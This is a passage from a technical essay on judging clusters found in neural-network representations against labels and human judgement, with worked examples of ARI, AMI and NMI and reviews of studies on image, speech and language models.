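The 100 photographs form 4,950 pairs, of which 2,450 share a label. In the clusters by setting, 2,450 pairs share a cluster, and 1,200 of those also share a label. About 1,213 would be expected by chance, so the ARI is −12.6/1,237.4, or −0.01. In the four clusters, all 1,200 pairs that share a cluster also share a label, compared with 594 expected by chance, so the ARI is 0.49. In the single-photo grouping, no two photographs share a cluster, so the ARI is 0.

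| Grouping | Purity | Matched accuracy | NMI | AMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, by species | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two clusters, by setting | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Four clusters, by both | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 100 single-photo clusters | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

AMI and ARI are the safest of the five for comparing groupings with different K, but they have limitations. Large clusters dominate the ARI because it counts pairs of inputs, and a cluster of 1,000 inputs contains 499,500 pairs while a cluster of ten contains 45. Lei and colleagues give an example in which the ARI, like the Rand index, has a bias that depends on the labels. Neither score is a percentage of correct answers. Nothing is wrong with any of the four clusters, but they score 0.66 on one measure and 0.49 on the other.

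The row for the clusters by setting matters most for interpretability. This grouping scores near zero on every chance-corrected measure, but anyone who looked through the photographs would understand it at once. If the labels had been "indoors" and "outdoors", the same two clusters would have scored 1 in every column. So a score near zero can mean that the clusters are meaningless, or that nobody labelled the distinction they follow.

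### Classes that are not clusters

Even labels for the right subject can be a poor standard, because one class may form several separate groups and two classes may run together into one. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (Zhang, Zhong and Yuan, 2019) demonstrates this with about 3,000 points in a plane. One class was a single blob of about 800 points, and the other consisted of two blobs of about 1,000 and 1,200. K-means with K = 2 reproduced the classes exactly, for an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 1.000. With K = 3 it separated the three visible blobs, and the ARI fell to 0.499.

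The *silhouette coefficient*, which uses no labels, compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to other clusters. It ranked the results the other way round, with 0.746 for three clusters and 0.608 for two. The mutual information with the classes was the same in both cases, so the three clusters identified a point's class just as well as the two did. The NMI still dropped from 1.000 to 0.695, purely because there was an extra cluster. (Zhang and colleagues print the square-root formula for NMI, but that would give about 0.73. Their figure fits the ordinary average.)

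The ARI arguably measured what it should here, since two clusters match the labels better than three. But it would be a mistake to conclude that two clusters describe the data better.

Zhang and colleagues found similar problems in real data. In a sample of 400 people's heights and weights, men and women overlapped so much that one cluster seemed the natural description, but any single cluster scores 0. In wrist-sensor data from people on stairs, the recordings of going down formed two dense regions, one of which overlapped with the recordings of going up. K-means with two clusters had an ARI of −0.070 and a silhouette of 0.702, while the labels had a silhouette of −0.035. Their example of a split class in six-dimensional medical data is weaker because it relies on two-dimensional maps, and they chose the axes of one map to show the split.

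Maps of high-dimensional vectors can create or hide groups. People often judge such a map by whether the labelled classes appear as separate groups. But if two classes overlap in the original vectors, an accurate map shows the overlap and scores badly, while a map that pulls the classes apart scores well. *Classes are not Clusters* (Jeon, Kuo and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring how clearly the classes separate in the original vectors and in the map, and counting any difference as an error. It also points out that labels can come from a source unrelated to the data's features, in which case no method could be expected to find them.

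It is hard to say how common bad labels are. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) describes a dataset that has six labels but may have only three clusters. *On the Use of Relative Validity Indices for Comparing Clustering Approaches* (2024) reports that for many labelled datasets, a wide range of methods produced no partition that came close to matching the labels. It suggests that those labels may not be meaningful for clustering, but notes that some of the data may have no cluster structure.

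The choice of labelled data can change which method looks best. Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets*, ranked nine clustering methods by their average AMI on 96 labelled datasets. DBSCAN, which joins points connected through dense regions, came eighth across all 96 datasets but first on the one-third whose labels best matched visible groups.

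Jeon and colleagues also tested whether the accuracy of ordinary classifiers predicts how well a dataset's classes form clusters, which they estimated by taking the best score that any of the nine clustering methods achieved. With AMI as the score, accuracy was a poor predictor, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.54 for eight kinds of classifier. Their own measures, which check directly whether each class is compact and separate, reached 0.90. Part of that gap may arise because the scores being predicted came from clustering algorithms. But classifiers can also be expected to do badly because two classes can fill the two halves of one continuous cloud, where a classifier separates them perfectly but a clustering method has no gap to find. A probe may therefore read a category from a representation very accurately even though no cluster corresponds to it.

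### The case for using labels anyway

Dom knew that a score against labels depends on the chosen classification, but still held that such scores "tend to be the most reliable", largely because of problems with the alternatives. A label-free measure such as the silhouette assumes a particular definition of a good cluster. If we trusted that definition completely, we could have the algorithm optimise it directly and there would be nothing left to evaluate. Such a measure can also mislead, as it did when k-means scored well on the evenly filled square, which had no groups to find. People can judge clusters directly, but this is slow and they have to repeat it for every new method or setting. With labels, people do the work once, and everyone can then test any number of methods against the same standard.

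This is a good argument if, as Dom assumes, the intended users would be happy with clusters that match the labelled classes. Someone building a tool to sort documents can often arrange this, but a researcher studying a neural network can't, because the purpose is to find out how the network groups its inputs, and those groups may differ from the labelled classes.

An ARI near 1 on a large, balanced collection is very unlikely to arise by chance, so it is good evidence that the clusters follow the labels or something closely tied to them. In the folder where nearly all the dog photographs came from one phone, the clusters followed the camera. A low ARI is much weaker evidence against the clusters, particularly if they have been compared with only one set of labels.

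In *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*, Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025) treat labels as a way to specify what kind of clustering someone cares about in a given setting, and accept that the same data may have several valid groupings. They also show that a clustering can have the correct number of clusters and still be poor. In one example, the data has four groups, but k-means does better with K = 3 than with K = 4, where it finds the wrong four clusters.

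An obvious improvement is to use more than one set of labels. The benchmark collection in *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?* (2022) has at least one expert grouping for each dataset and several for some. If our photographs were also labelled "indoors" or "outdoors", both sensible groupings would look much better. But extra labels help only with distinctions that someone thought to record. The networks that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues studied kept track of the path through an artificial grammar, which few people would have labelled in advance.

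### Better scores

Some of the trouble comes from the scores, and better ones can reduce it. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, identify two faults in NMI and propose a corrected measure. NMI ignores the information in the table of counts itself, and its denominator depends on the clusters being tested. When they compared algorithms for finding communities in networks, these biases significantly affected which algorithm seemed best.

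Dom had earlier addressed the cost of the table with a measure based on message length. Suppose a colleague already has our clusters and we want to send her the label of every photograph. We must also send the table of counts, because she needs it to decode the message. With $L$ labels, the cost per photograph in bits is

$$H(\text{labels}\mid\text{clusters})+\frac1N\sum_k\log_2\binom{a_k+L-1}{L-1}.$$

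The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the cluster, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the table. Without any clusters, each label would take one bit. Clusters by species reduce this to 0.11 bits, and the four clusters reduce it to 0.19. The single-photo clusters save nothing, since they still require 1 bit per label, and the clusters by setting require 1.11. This measure seems fairer than the ARI to a method that finds sensible subgroups, since the four clusters come close to the best possible result. As with the other measures, the clusters by setting appear useless.

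Tiffeau-Mayer argues against using a single number at all, because there are two kinds of error to trade off. Clusters can mix categories, and they can break categories up. He measures these separately as

$$\text{homogeneity}=1-\frac{H(\text{labels}\mid\text{clusters})}{H(\text{labels})},\qquad \text{parsimony}=1-\frac{H(\text{clusters}\mid\text{labels})}{\log_2 N-H(\text{labels})}.$$

The clusters by setting have a homogeneity of 0 and a parsimony of 0.82. The four clusters have a homogeneity of 1 and a parsimony of 0.82, so they split the species but never mix them. The single-photo clusters have 1 and 0. Tiffeau-Mayer proves that splitting clusters further can't lower homogeneity or raise parsimony. Completeness, an older measure paired with homogeneity, can rise when clusters are split. It is 0 for the clusters by setting but 0.15 for the single-photo clusters.

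He tested the idea on 2,000 images of handwritten digits, using pixel values rather than a network's representations. As the number of k-means clusters rose from about eight to about 100, AMI stayed near 0.5, while homogeneity rose markedly and parsimony fell. AMI alone would have given little guidance on how many clusters to use, and would not have shown the large difference between the groupings.

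Parsimony also has drawbacks. It depends on the size of the collection, so the four clusters would score 0.92 instead of 0.82 with 10,000 photographs in the same proportions. Using it also means assuming that the labels capture all the meaningful structure, so that any finer division is unnecessary. Tiffeau-Mayer recognises that this assumption is wrong when the goal is to discover subgroups, as it often is in interpretability.

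Fränti wants a score that people can explain. On an artificial dataset with 100 known groups, one algorithm misplaced 18 of its clusters and still had an NMI of 0.96. He recommends the *centroid index*, which matches each centroid to the nearest one in the other grouping and counts those left unmatched. This result scores 18. A variant matches clusters by the inputs they share. Our four clusters would score 2 on this variant, because two of them have no label of their own. The count is easy to understand, but it is the same whether an extra cluster is pointless or informative, and the original index doesn't count small errors at the edges of clusters.

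All these scores assume that each photograph belongs to exactly one group, whereas a photograph can activate several features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or none of those under study. An SAE with one feature each for cats, dogs, indoors and outdoors would describe our collection perfectly, but each photograph would belong to two groups, so the formulas above would not apply. *A Pragmatic Method for Comparing Clusterings with Overlaps and Outliers* (2026) proposes a similarity measure for such cases and reports that the measure avoids several common biases. To use it on an SAE, a researcher would first have to decide how strongly a feature must be active for a photograph to belong to its group. That threshold would affect the score much as K does for clusters.

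## What comparison with labels has found in image, speech and language models

Labels are easiest to find for images because people have already sorted millions of photographs. In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) used networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They clustered the networks' representations of 26 labelled datasets, including new ImageNet photographs, sketches, satellite images, faces and handwritten digits.

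Some of the networks were supervised, meaning they had learned to predict the ImageNet labels. The others were *self-supervised*, meaning they had learned from the same photographs without labels, using a task made from the images themselves. MoCo-v3, for example, learns to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one photograph and different vectors to different photographs. DINO takes one altered copy and learns to predict a second network's output for another copy. MAE learns to fill in large missing parts of photographs. Lowe and colleagues left out DINOv2, which learned from a much broader collection, because the usual test images would not have been new to it. Their results therefore apply to networks trained on ImageNet alone.

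They averaged the adjusted mutual information (AMI) over six clustering procedures. For most of the trained networks, they first reduced the vectors to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep near neighbours together. The clustering itself used no labels, but they chose this step and the other settings by how well the resulting clusters matched ImageNet's labels. They then kept the settings fixed for all the other datasets. They also gave k-means and two of the other procedures the true number of categories in the labels.

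These are some of the averages for one architecture, ResNet-50, with AMI multiplied by 100:

| Dataset and labels | Raw pixels | Untrained network | MoCo-v3 | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 2 | 2 | 47 | 70 |
| Flowers, 102 kinds | 16 | 13 | 76 | 62 |
| Cars, 196 models | 2 | 2 | 11 | 22 |
| Aircraft, 100 variants | 4 | 3 | 19 | 15 |
| Faces, 1,000 people | 4 | 2 | 11 | 8 |
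| Faces, age in years | 3 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 54 | 37 | 82 | 71 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 48 | 37 | 64 | 63 |
| House-number digits (SVHN) | 2 | 1 | 12 | 6 |

On ImageNet, nearly all of the agreement with the labels must come from training. MoCo-v3, which was trained without labels, scored 47, while raw pixels and an untrained network each scored 2. This is good evidence that a network can learn groups much like ours from photographs alone.

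MNIST is very different because its digits are centred, similar in size and white on black, so two sevens share many bright pixels. Clustering the pixels directly gives 54. With spectral clustering, one of the six procedures, raw pixels scored 70, the same as the supervised network. Lowe and colleagues call the results for raw pixels and untrained networks negligible on all datasets, but this is inconsistent with their own figures for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. An AMI of 0.7 between a network's clusters and handwritten digits therefore doesn't show, on its own, that the network has learned anything relevant.

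SVHN has the same ten labels as MNIST, but the digits come from photographs of house numbers, in many colours and often with other digits beside them. Clustering raw pixels does not work here, and no network in the study averaged more than 12. The researchers looked at the clusters and found that they followed the colour and font of the digits more than which digit was in the middle. This is a sensible way to sort photographs of house numbers, but it scores badly because the labels record only the digit.

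### When the labels are finer than the clusters

Agreement was also low for aircraft, cars and faces, where the labels make much finer distinctions than most ImageNet categories. The age labels for faces are particularly demanding because 34 and 35 are separate categories and AMI gives no credit for a near miss. Even a person who sorted the faces carefully would probably score badly. Flowers were the exception among the fine-grained datasets. The highest average there was 88, for a version of DINO that uses a different architecture, the vision transformer.

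Lowe and colleagues studied the effect of label fineness more directly with iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs labelled at seven levels from kingdom to species. They measured what share of the uncertainty about a photograph's label knowing its cluster removed, corrected for chance. The share was high for kingdom, phylum and class but fell steeply at finer levels, and no network exceeded 10% for species. The photographs were the same at every level, so how well the clusters match biological classification depends on the level used.

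Despite these low scores, the representations may still contain the finer information, and a probe might find it. MAE's clusters, for example, scored only 21 to 23 on ImageNet, compared with 57 for MoCo-v3 and 64 for DINO on the same architecture. After further training on ImageNet's labels, MAE scored 78, about as high as any network in the study. The extra training changed the representation, but MAE had probably learned more than was apparent from its original clusters.

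### Backgrounds and training labels

A cluster can match object labels even when no object is visible. Lowe and colleagues used ImageNet photographs from nine broad categories and several altered versions of them, including one in which background texture covers the whole box around the object. On that version, the supervised ResNet-50's clusters still had an AMI of 26 with the object labels, and the self-supervised ones scored 17 to 22. Presumably the backgrounds correlate with the categories, much as the phone camera correlated with dogs in our invented folder.

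Two other versions have each object on a new background. The supervised network scored 71 with backgrounds from photographs of the same category and 60 with random backgrounds. VICReg, another self-supervised method, fell from 58 to 40. Its larger drop is surprising because the self-supervised networks had matched the labels less well when only the background was left. Lowe and colleagues suggest that supervised networks are better at prioritizing the object over the background, whereas most self-supervised ones combine the two. This fits MoCo-v3's training task, which is to tell individual photographs apart using anything in them.

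Training on labels also makes the clusters match those labels more closely. Further training the self-supervised networks to predict ImageNet categories raised agreement on ImageNet and similar datasets by about 11 points on average (leaving out MAE). On the datasets least like ImageNet, agreement fell by about 6 points. The ResNet-50 version of MoCo-v3 rose from 47 to 69 on ImageNet but fell from 82 to 58 on MNIST. A supervised network's high score on ImageNet is weak evidence that ImageNet's categories are natural ones to find in photographs, because the network was trained to separate those categories.

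Without labels, a researcher would have to judge clusters by a measure such as the silhouette coefficient. Lowe and colleagues found that ranking results by this coefficient gave much the same order as ranking them by AMI, especially when they calculated the coefficient after UMAP. This is encouraging for unlabelled collections, although the comparison pooled easy and hard datasets, which would produce some correlation anyway, and the relationship did not hold for untrained networks.

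### Predicting the cluster from many labels

A single set of labels misses a lot. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) describes a way to remedy this by using many sets at once. The method reverses an ordinary probe, using a list of an image's attributes to predict which cluster the image belongs to.

Laina and colleagues first ran k-means with K = 1,000 on a network's representations of the ImageNet photographs. They then described each photograph with a long list of yes-or-no attributes, which covered its ImageNet category, objects, scenes, materials, textures, colours and a few properties such as photographic style. Labelling the attributes that ImageNet doesn't supply by hand would have taken too long, so they used classifiers that others had trained for each kind. Finally, they trained a linear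 model to predict the cluster from the attributes and tested it on photographs it hadn't seen.

If $C$ is the cluster and $y$ the list of attributes, the information they share is

$$I(C;y)=H(C)-H(C\mid y).$$

We calculate the first term, $H(C)$, from the cluster sizes. The second is the uncertainty about the cluster that remains once we know the attributes. We can't calculate it exactly because there are thousands of possible attribute combinations, but the linear model's average cross-entropy loss can't be lower than the true value. Subtracting this loss from $H(C)$ therefore gives an estimate that, apart from sampling error, can't exceed the true information.

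Laina and colleagues illustrate the advantage with coloured shapes. Suppose a network gives each shape two numbers, and the shapes form four tight groups at the corners of a square:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Red squares | Blue circles |
| Bottom | Blue squares | Red circles |

A vertical line separates squares from circles, so a linear probe for shape is always right. No straight line separates red from blue, because the red clusters lie at opposite corners. The best line classifies three of the four clusters correctly, and a standard probe trained on this symmetrical arrangement does no better than guessing. Someone who relied on linear probes would report that the representation contains shape but not colour, even though every cluster has one colour and one shape.

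The reverse probe learns this easily. It can give the top-left cluster one point for "red" and one for "square", and score the other three clusters in the same way. A red square then scores 2 for its own cluster, 1 for each cluster that shares one attribute with it, and 0 for the blue circles. Making the points larger brings the predicted probability of the correct cluster as close to 1 as desired, so the attributes remove all two bits of uncertainty about which of the four clusters an item belongs to.

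The reverse probe also can't describe some clusters. Suppose k-means had put red squares and blue circles in one cluster, and red circles and blue squares in another. Colour and shape together would still determine the cluster, but no sum of points for single attributes would, and the estimated information would be zero. This limitation seems acceptable for the sake of a simple model, because most people wouldn't call "red squares and blue circles" a concept.

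With ImageNet, the method found several combinations that single labels would have hidden. Two clusters from MoCo-v2, an earlier version of MoCo-v3, both matched the label "French horn", and the linear model often confused them. Adding attributes such as "person" sharply reduced the confusion, because one of the clusters showed people playing the instrument. Scene labels similarly separated a cluster of volcanoes from one of mountains with creeks. With the ImageNet labels alone, each pair would have looked like one category split for no reason.

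Adding labels raised normalised mutual information (NMI) more for older networks than for newer ones. For the original MoCo, NMI was 47.7 out of 100 with ImageNet categories alone, and adding scenes raised it by 2.9 points. For MoCo-v3, it started at 67.7 and rose by 0.3. Some additions lowered the score slightly. Adding labels can't reduce the true mutual information, so these decreases must come from errors in the estimate.

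The reverse probe also ranked networks differently from the usual linear probe for ImageNet categories. On the ResNet-50 architecture, DINO beat a method called OBoW on the linear probe, 75.3% to 73.8%, but had a lower NMI on the reverse probe, 68.7 to 71.5. Laina and colleagues noticed that networks trained with some form of clustering tended to do well on the reverse probe. The test may favour them, since it begins by running k-means on their representations.

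My main doubt is that most of the attributes come from classifiers, which are neural networks too and may rely on the same backgrounds or textures as the network under study. Laina and colleagues argue that the classifiers' errors are small compared with the noise in the relationship they want to measure. That argument covers random errors, but if both networks mistake the same blue background for water, the shared error will count as agreement with a human concept.

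### Speech sounds

For speech, the natural labels are *phones*, the individual sounds of a language, such as the "t" and "n" in "ten". In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) cut recordings into very short frames, ran k-means on simple acoustic measurements of the frames, and trained a speech network to predict the cluster numbers for hidden stretches of sound. Then they clustered the network's own representations and used those clusters as the targets for another round of training.

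Two measures were used to compare the clusters with phones. *Phone purity* is the share of frames whose phone is the most common one in their cluster, and *cluster purity* is the share of frames that fall in the most common cluster for their phone. Clusters of the network's own representations matched phones considerably better than the acoustic clusters used as its first training targets, so the network learned more than how to copy those targets.

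Phone purity and cluster purity diverge when there are many clusters. English has roughly 40 phones, and HuBERT's second round used 500 clusters. If the frames of one phone were spread evenly over 12 clusters, and those clusters contained no other phone, phone purity would be perfect but cluster purity would be only 0.08. Low cluster purity may therefore mean that the clusters are finer than phones, and is not a failure in itself. A "t", for instance, consists of a short silence followed by a burst of air, which could reasonably go in separate clusters. To check whether a split follows such a boundary, a researcher would need labels for the parts of a phone.

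### Word clusters in BERT

Elman clustered 29 words, and later researchers have done much the same with real text. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, studied BERT, a language model from 2018 that learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. They took 250,000 sentences from news articles, left out very common words and words that occurred only once, and kept about 210,000 word occurrences. For each occurrence, they recorded the vector that enters BERT's first layer and the vector at each of its 12 layers. They clustered each set of vectors hierarchically with Ward's rule.

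The researchers cut each tree into 1,000 clusters. They chose this number, K, by hand because two common methods for choosing it, one of them based on the silhouette, gave unreliable results. They tried to avoid having many tiny clusters or many clusters with over 1,000 occurrences.

They counted a cluster as matching a category if at least 90% of its occurrences belonged to that category. In the last layer, 297 of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech, such as plural noun or cardinal number. Merging the parts of speech into nine broader classes raised the share to 50%. Capitalization patterns matched 23% of the clusters, and each of the other kinds of category, which included grammatical roles and groups of words with related meanings, matched fewer than 10%. A cluster could match more than one kind of category.

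Chance can't explain the part-of-speech figures. Suppose half of all the words were nouns, and an average cluster held 21 words with ten occurrences each. If words were assigned to clusters at random, only about one cluster in 9,000 would have at least 19 nouns among its 21 words.

But the 90% rule is a form of purity, so a hundred separate clusters of nouns would all count as matches. For four kinds of category, including parts of speech, the labels came from classifiers that Dalvi and colleagues had built on BERT, which makes the comparison less independent than it appears. This probably matters little for parts of speech, because such classifiers label them accurately.

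Some clusters that matched no category were still meaningful to people. Three annotators looked at 279 clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences in which the words occurred. After settling their disagreements, they judged 243 (87%) meaningful, a far larger share than matched any one set of labels. Some clusters mixed categories in an obvious way, for example by containing several verb forms. Another consisted of compound words, for which the researchers had no label. The annotators could make no sense of the remaining 36 clusters.

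A matching label can also be too broad to show how two clusters differ. Two neighbouring clusters in the tree held decimal numbers, and both matched the part of speech "cardinal number". One contained percentages, such as the 9.6 in "9.6%", and the other contained amounts of money, such as the 9.6 in "9.6 billion euros".

Dalvi and colleagues also read some clusters as evidence of bias. One cluster grouped words such as "mothers" and "granny" with "maid", "nanny" and "housekeeper". It also included "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff keeping good records, where nothing suggests a woman. BERT could plausibly have learned to associate these jobs with women from its training text. The headline is weaker evidence of bias, because "housekeeping" may have been grouped with "housekeeper" for its similar spelling.

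### Other models and other layers

Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues applied the same method to seven models in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022), with a wide range of categories but no annotators. Averaged over the layers, the share of clusters that matched at least one category ranged from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for the multilingual model XLM-R. It was 47.2% for the version of BERT that Dalvi and colleagues had studied. The printed formula for a match divides by the size of the category, so a cluster would have to contain 90% of all nouns to match the noun category. The results only make sense if Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues divided by the size of the cluster, as Dalvi and colleagues did.

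XLM-R's higher agreement with the labels may partly reflect how it splits words, rather than how much it has learned about language. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that harder training tasks, such as learning many languages, lead models to learn more linguistic properties, but they also attribute much of the difference to word splitting. Language models split rare words into pieces, and multilingual models split them into more and smaller pieces because one vocabulary has to serve many languages. Words that share a piece then get similar vectors in the early layers. As many as 48% of clusters matched a shared string of letters, and such strings often have no meaning. Agreement also didn't follow ability, since XLNet matched fewer categories than BERT but outperforms it on a standard set of language tasks.

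In the early layers, many clusters held words with the same letters or endings, or words that a dictionary of meanings groups together, such as parts of the face. Parts of speech and other grammatical categories matched the clusters best in the middle and later layers, around layers 8 to 10 in many models. ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer, and its clusters changed much less from layer to layer. This suggests that the changes in the other models depend on their layers having learned different operations.

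Later layers can match the dictionaries less well even if they represent the meanings of words better. The dictionaries give each word the same category wherever it occurs, and the vector that enters the first layer for that word is also always the same. Later layers add information from the sentence, which can move two uses of "bank" apart even though the dictionaries give both the same category.

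Sajjad and colleagues also examined the clusters without a match, which made up between 28% and 56% of the total. One held place names and related adjectives, and another held verbs about thinking in several tenses. Combinations of three existing categories could explain most of the unmatched clusters. This is limited evidence that the clusters are meaningful, because broad combinations fit almost anything. For example, "noun, verb or adjective" covers most of the words in a news article other than function words. The cluster of thinking verbs is better evidence, because people recognise it at once even though a list of verb forms leaves out the meaning its members share.

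### Categories from psychology experiments

The studies above took their labels from linguists and software. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) instead compared language models with categories that psychologists had tested on people in the 1970s. The data covers 1,049 items in 34 everyday categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture, along with people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

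Shani and colleagues ran k-means on the items' vectors from more than 40 models, with K set to the number of human categories. The models ranged from 300 million to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The average AMI was about 0.45 for the vectors that enter the first layer, which don't depend on context, and about 0.55 for vectors from each model's best layer. The second figure is slightly inflated because the researchers used the human categories to pick the best layer.

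Model size mattered surprisingly little. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which matched or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it, came close to the best scores of modern models. So most of this agreement can be achieved using only information about which words occur together, without anything specific to modern language models.

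The agreement has to be learned, though, which makes everyday categories of words more like ImageNet than MNIST. Shani and colleagues followed OLMo-7B, a model whose developers published copies from throughout its training, and found that AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. It then improved slowly, while the layer with the best match moved from the 29th to the 23rd.

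The models matched people's ratings of typicality much less closely than they matched the categories. The researchers ranked items by the cosine between the vector for the item, such as "robin", and the vector for its category's name, such as "bird", then compared that order with people's ratings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order. Most models scored below 0.2. BERT's input vectors reached 0.38, and those of Word2Vec, GloVe and most BERT-type models scored between 0.25 and 0.40. The layers that best reproduced the categories did worse on typicality than the input vectors.

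Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their inner structure. The first claim is well supported, although an AMI of 0.55 still leaves plenty of disagreement. I'm less sure of the second, because the test assumes that a model would represent typicality as closeness to the category's name. "Bird" and "robin" appear in different sentences, so their vectors may differ for reasons unrelated to typicality. A low correlation shows that the cosine doesn't follow people's ratings, but the model might still represent typicality in some other form.

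They also argue that models organise words more efficiently than people do, at the expense of nuance. They score a grouping by

$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta\cdot\text{spread},$$

where $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits that the cluster reveals about which item we have, the spread is the average squared distance from an item to its centroid, and $\beta$ is 1. Lower is better. The clusters from every model scored lower than the human categories.

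I don't think this comparison supports the conclusion. K-means is designed to minimize the spread within clusters, so its clusters have a large advantage over any grouping made for another purpose. The human categories have no vectors of their own, so their spread presumably also has to be measured in a model's space.

Our four-word toy example shows the effect. K-means, which minimises spread, pairs "dogs" with "cats" and "jump" with "sleep", for a spread of 0.02 and a score of 1.02. Suppose someone who finds dogs lively and cats lazy pairs "dogs" with "jump" and "cats" with "sleep". Each cluster still reveals one bit, but the spread is 1.40 and the score is 2.40. The second grouping scores higher only because its spread is larger, which doesn't make it a richer or less efficient way of thinking about animals. Shani and colleagues themselves found no correlation between a model's score on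 this measure and its results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

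## Whether people and language models can recognise what a cluster has in common

Researchers can also test a cluster without labels by showing people its members and checking whether they can tell what the members have in common. People tend to be generous when asked whether a cluster "makes sense", so the better tests set a task with a right answer.

### Finding the word that does not belong

Chang, Gerrish and colleagues designed such a task for topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). A topic model is a statistical method that finds a chosen number of topics in unlabelled documents. Each topic gives certain words a high probability.

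In the *word intrusion* task, a participant looks at six words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. Five are the most probable words of one topic. The sixth, the intruder, is improbable in that topic but probable in another, so people can't spot it just because it is rare. Among "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". If the five topic words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and about one in six will be right.

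A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder, a word added from outside the topic. One topic from newspaper articles had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight participants picked "taxis", so at most one found the real intruder. The test is harsh here, since the other four words clearly belong together.

Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, was usually the best at predicting the words of unseen documents. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, the words that occurred had an average rank of 852 in its predictions, compared with 930 for a simpler model called LDA. But people found its topics the hardest to understand. It also did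 poorly when people read the start of an article and looked for the one topic out of four that didn't fit.

The test may explain part of this result. If two topics are closely related, an intruder from one can seem to belong in the other, and the correlated model is good at finding related topics. Still, better prediction did not lead to better agreement with people on either task. There is no obvious reason to expect a different result from k-means or an SAE, since squared distance and reconstruction error also measure only how well a method fits the data.

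The results also depend on what the participants know. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from the documents because the task required too much encyclopedic knowledge in early trials. A topic made up of the names of minor composers would be coherent, but most people would fail to find the intruder.

### Learning a cluster from examples

The images in a cluster may share something that is hard to put into words. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) therefore separates two properties. A cluster is *learnable* if people who have seen some of its images can recognise others, and *describable* if a short text works as well as those example images.

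To test learnability, a participant saw ten random images from a cluster and two new images, and chose which of the two belonged with the ten. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. To test describability, the participant saw the same two images but read a description instead of seeing the ten examples.

Laina and colleagues tested clusters from two self-supervised networks with the ResNet-50 architecture. SeLa sorts images into groups and learns to predict those groups at the same time. MoCo produces only vectors, so the researchers ran k-means on them. Each method gave 3,000 clusters of ImageNet photographs. They sampled 70 clusters from each and added 20 ordinary ImageNet categories as a check. They set 20 questions per cluster in each version of the test, about 12,000 in total. Three people answered each question, giving roughly 36,000 judgements from 25,829 participants.

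They grouped the clusters by how well they matched ImageNet's labels, using a measure that they also call purity but that differs from the share of the most common label:

$$\Pi=1-\frac{H(\text{labels in the cluster})}{\log 1000}.$$

A cluster with only one label scores 1. A cluster that scores 0.5 is as mixed as one with about 32 labels in equal numbers, and a score of 0.3 corresponds to about 126 labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of these groups.

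| Clusters | Purity | Examples, random alternative | Examples, similar alternative | Human description | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa | 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 | 55.3 | 84.2 | 78.7 |
| SeLa | 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 | 60.0 | 95.3 | 93.3 |
| SeLa | 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 | 72.2 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
| MoCo | 0.3–0.4 | 89.8 | 56.8 | 78.3 | 83.7 |
| MoCo | 0.4–0.5 | 93.8 | 63.2 | 95.0 | 90.7 |
| MoCo | 0.9–1.0 | 99.2 | 74.8 | 98.5 | 97.3 |
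| ImageNet categories | – | 99.0 | – | 95.6 | – |

People recognised new members of clusters with a purity between 0.4 and 0.5 about 94% of the time, even though these clusters mixed images from dozens of labelled categories. One SeLa cluster of middling purity showed babies. ImageNet has no category for babies, and the most common label in the cluster was "bassinet". The networks also tended to group dogs by fur, colour, pose or surroundings instead of by breed, as the labels do.

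The two networks' clusters also agreed more with each other than with ImageNet's labels. Adjusted mutual information, multiplied by 100, was 44.0 between SeLa and MoCo, compared with 40.7 between SeLa and the labels and 37.3 between MoCo and the labels. So two quite different training methods share some of the groupings that would be errors under ImageNet's labels.

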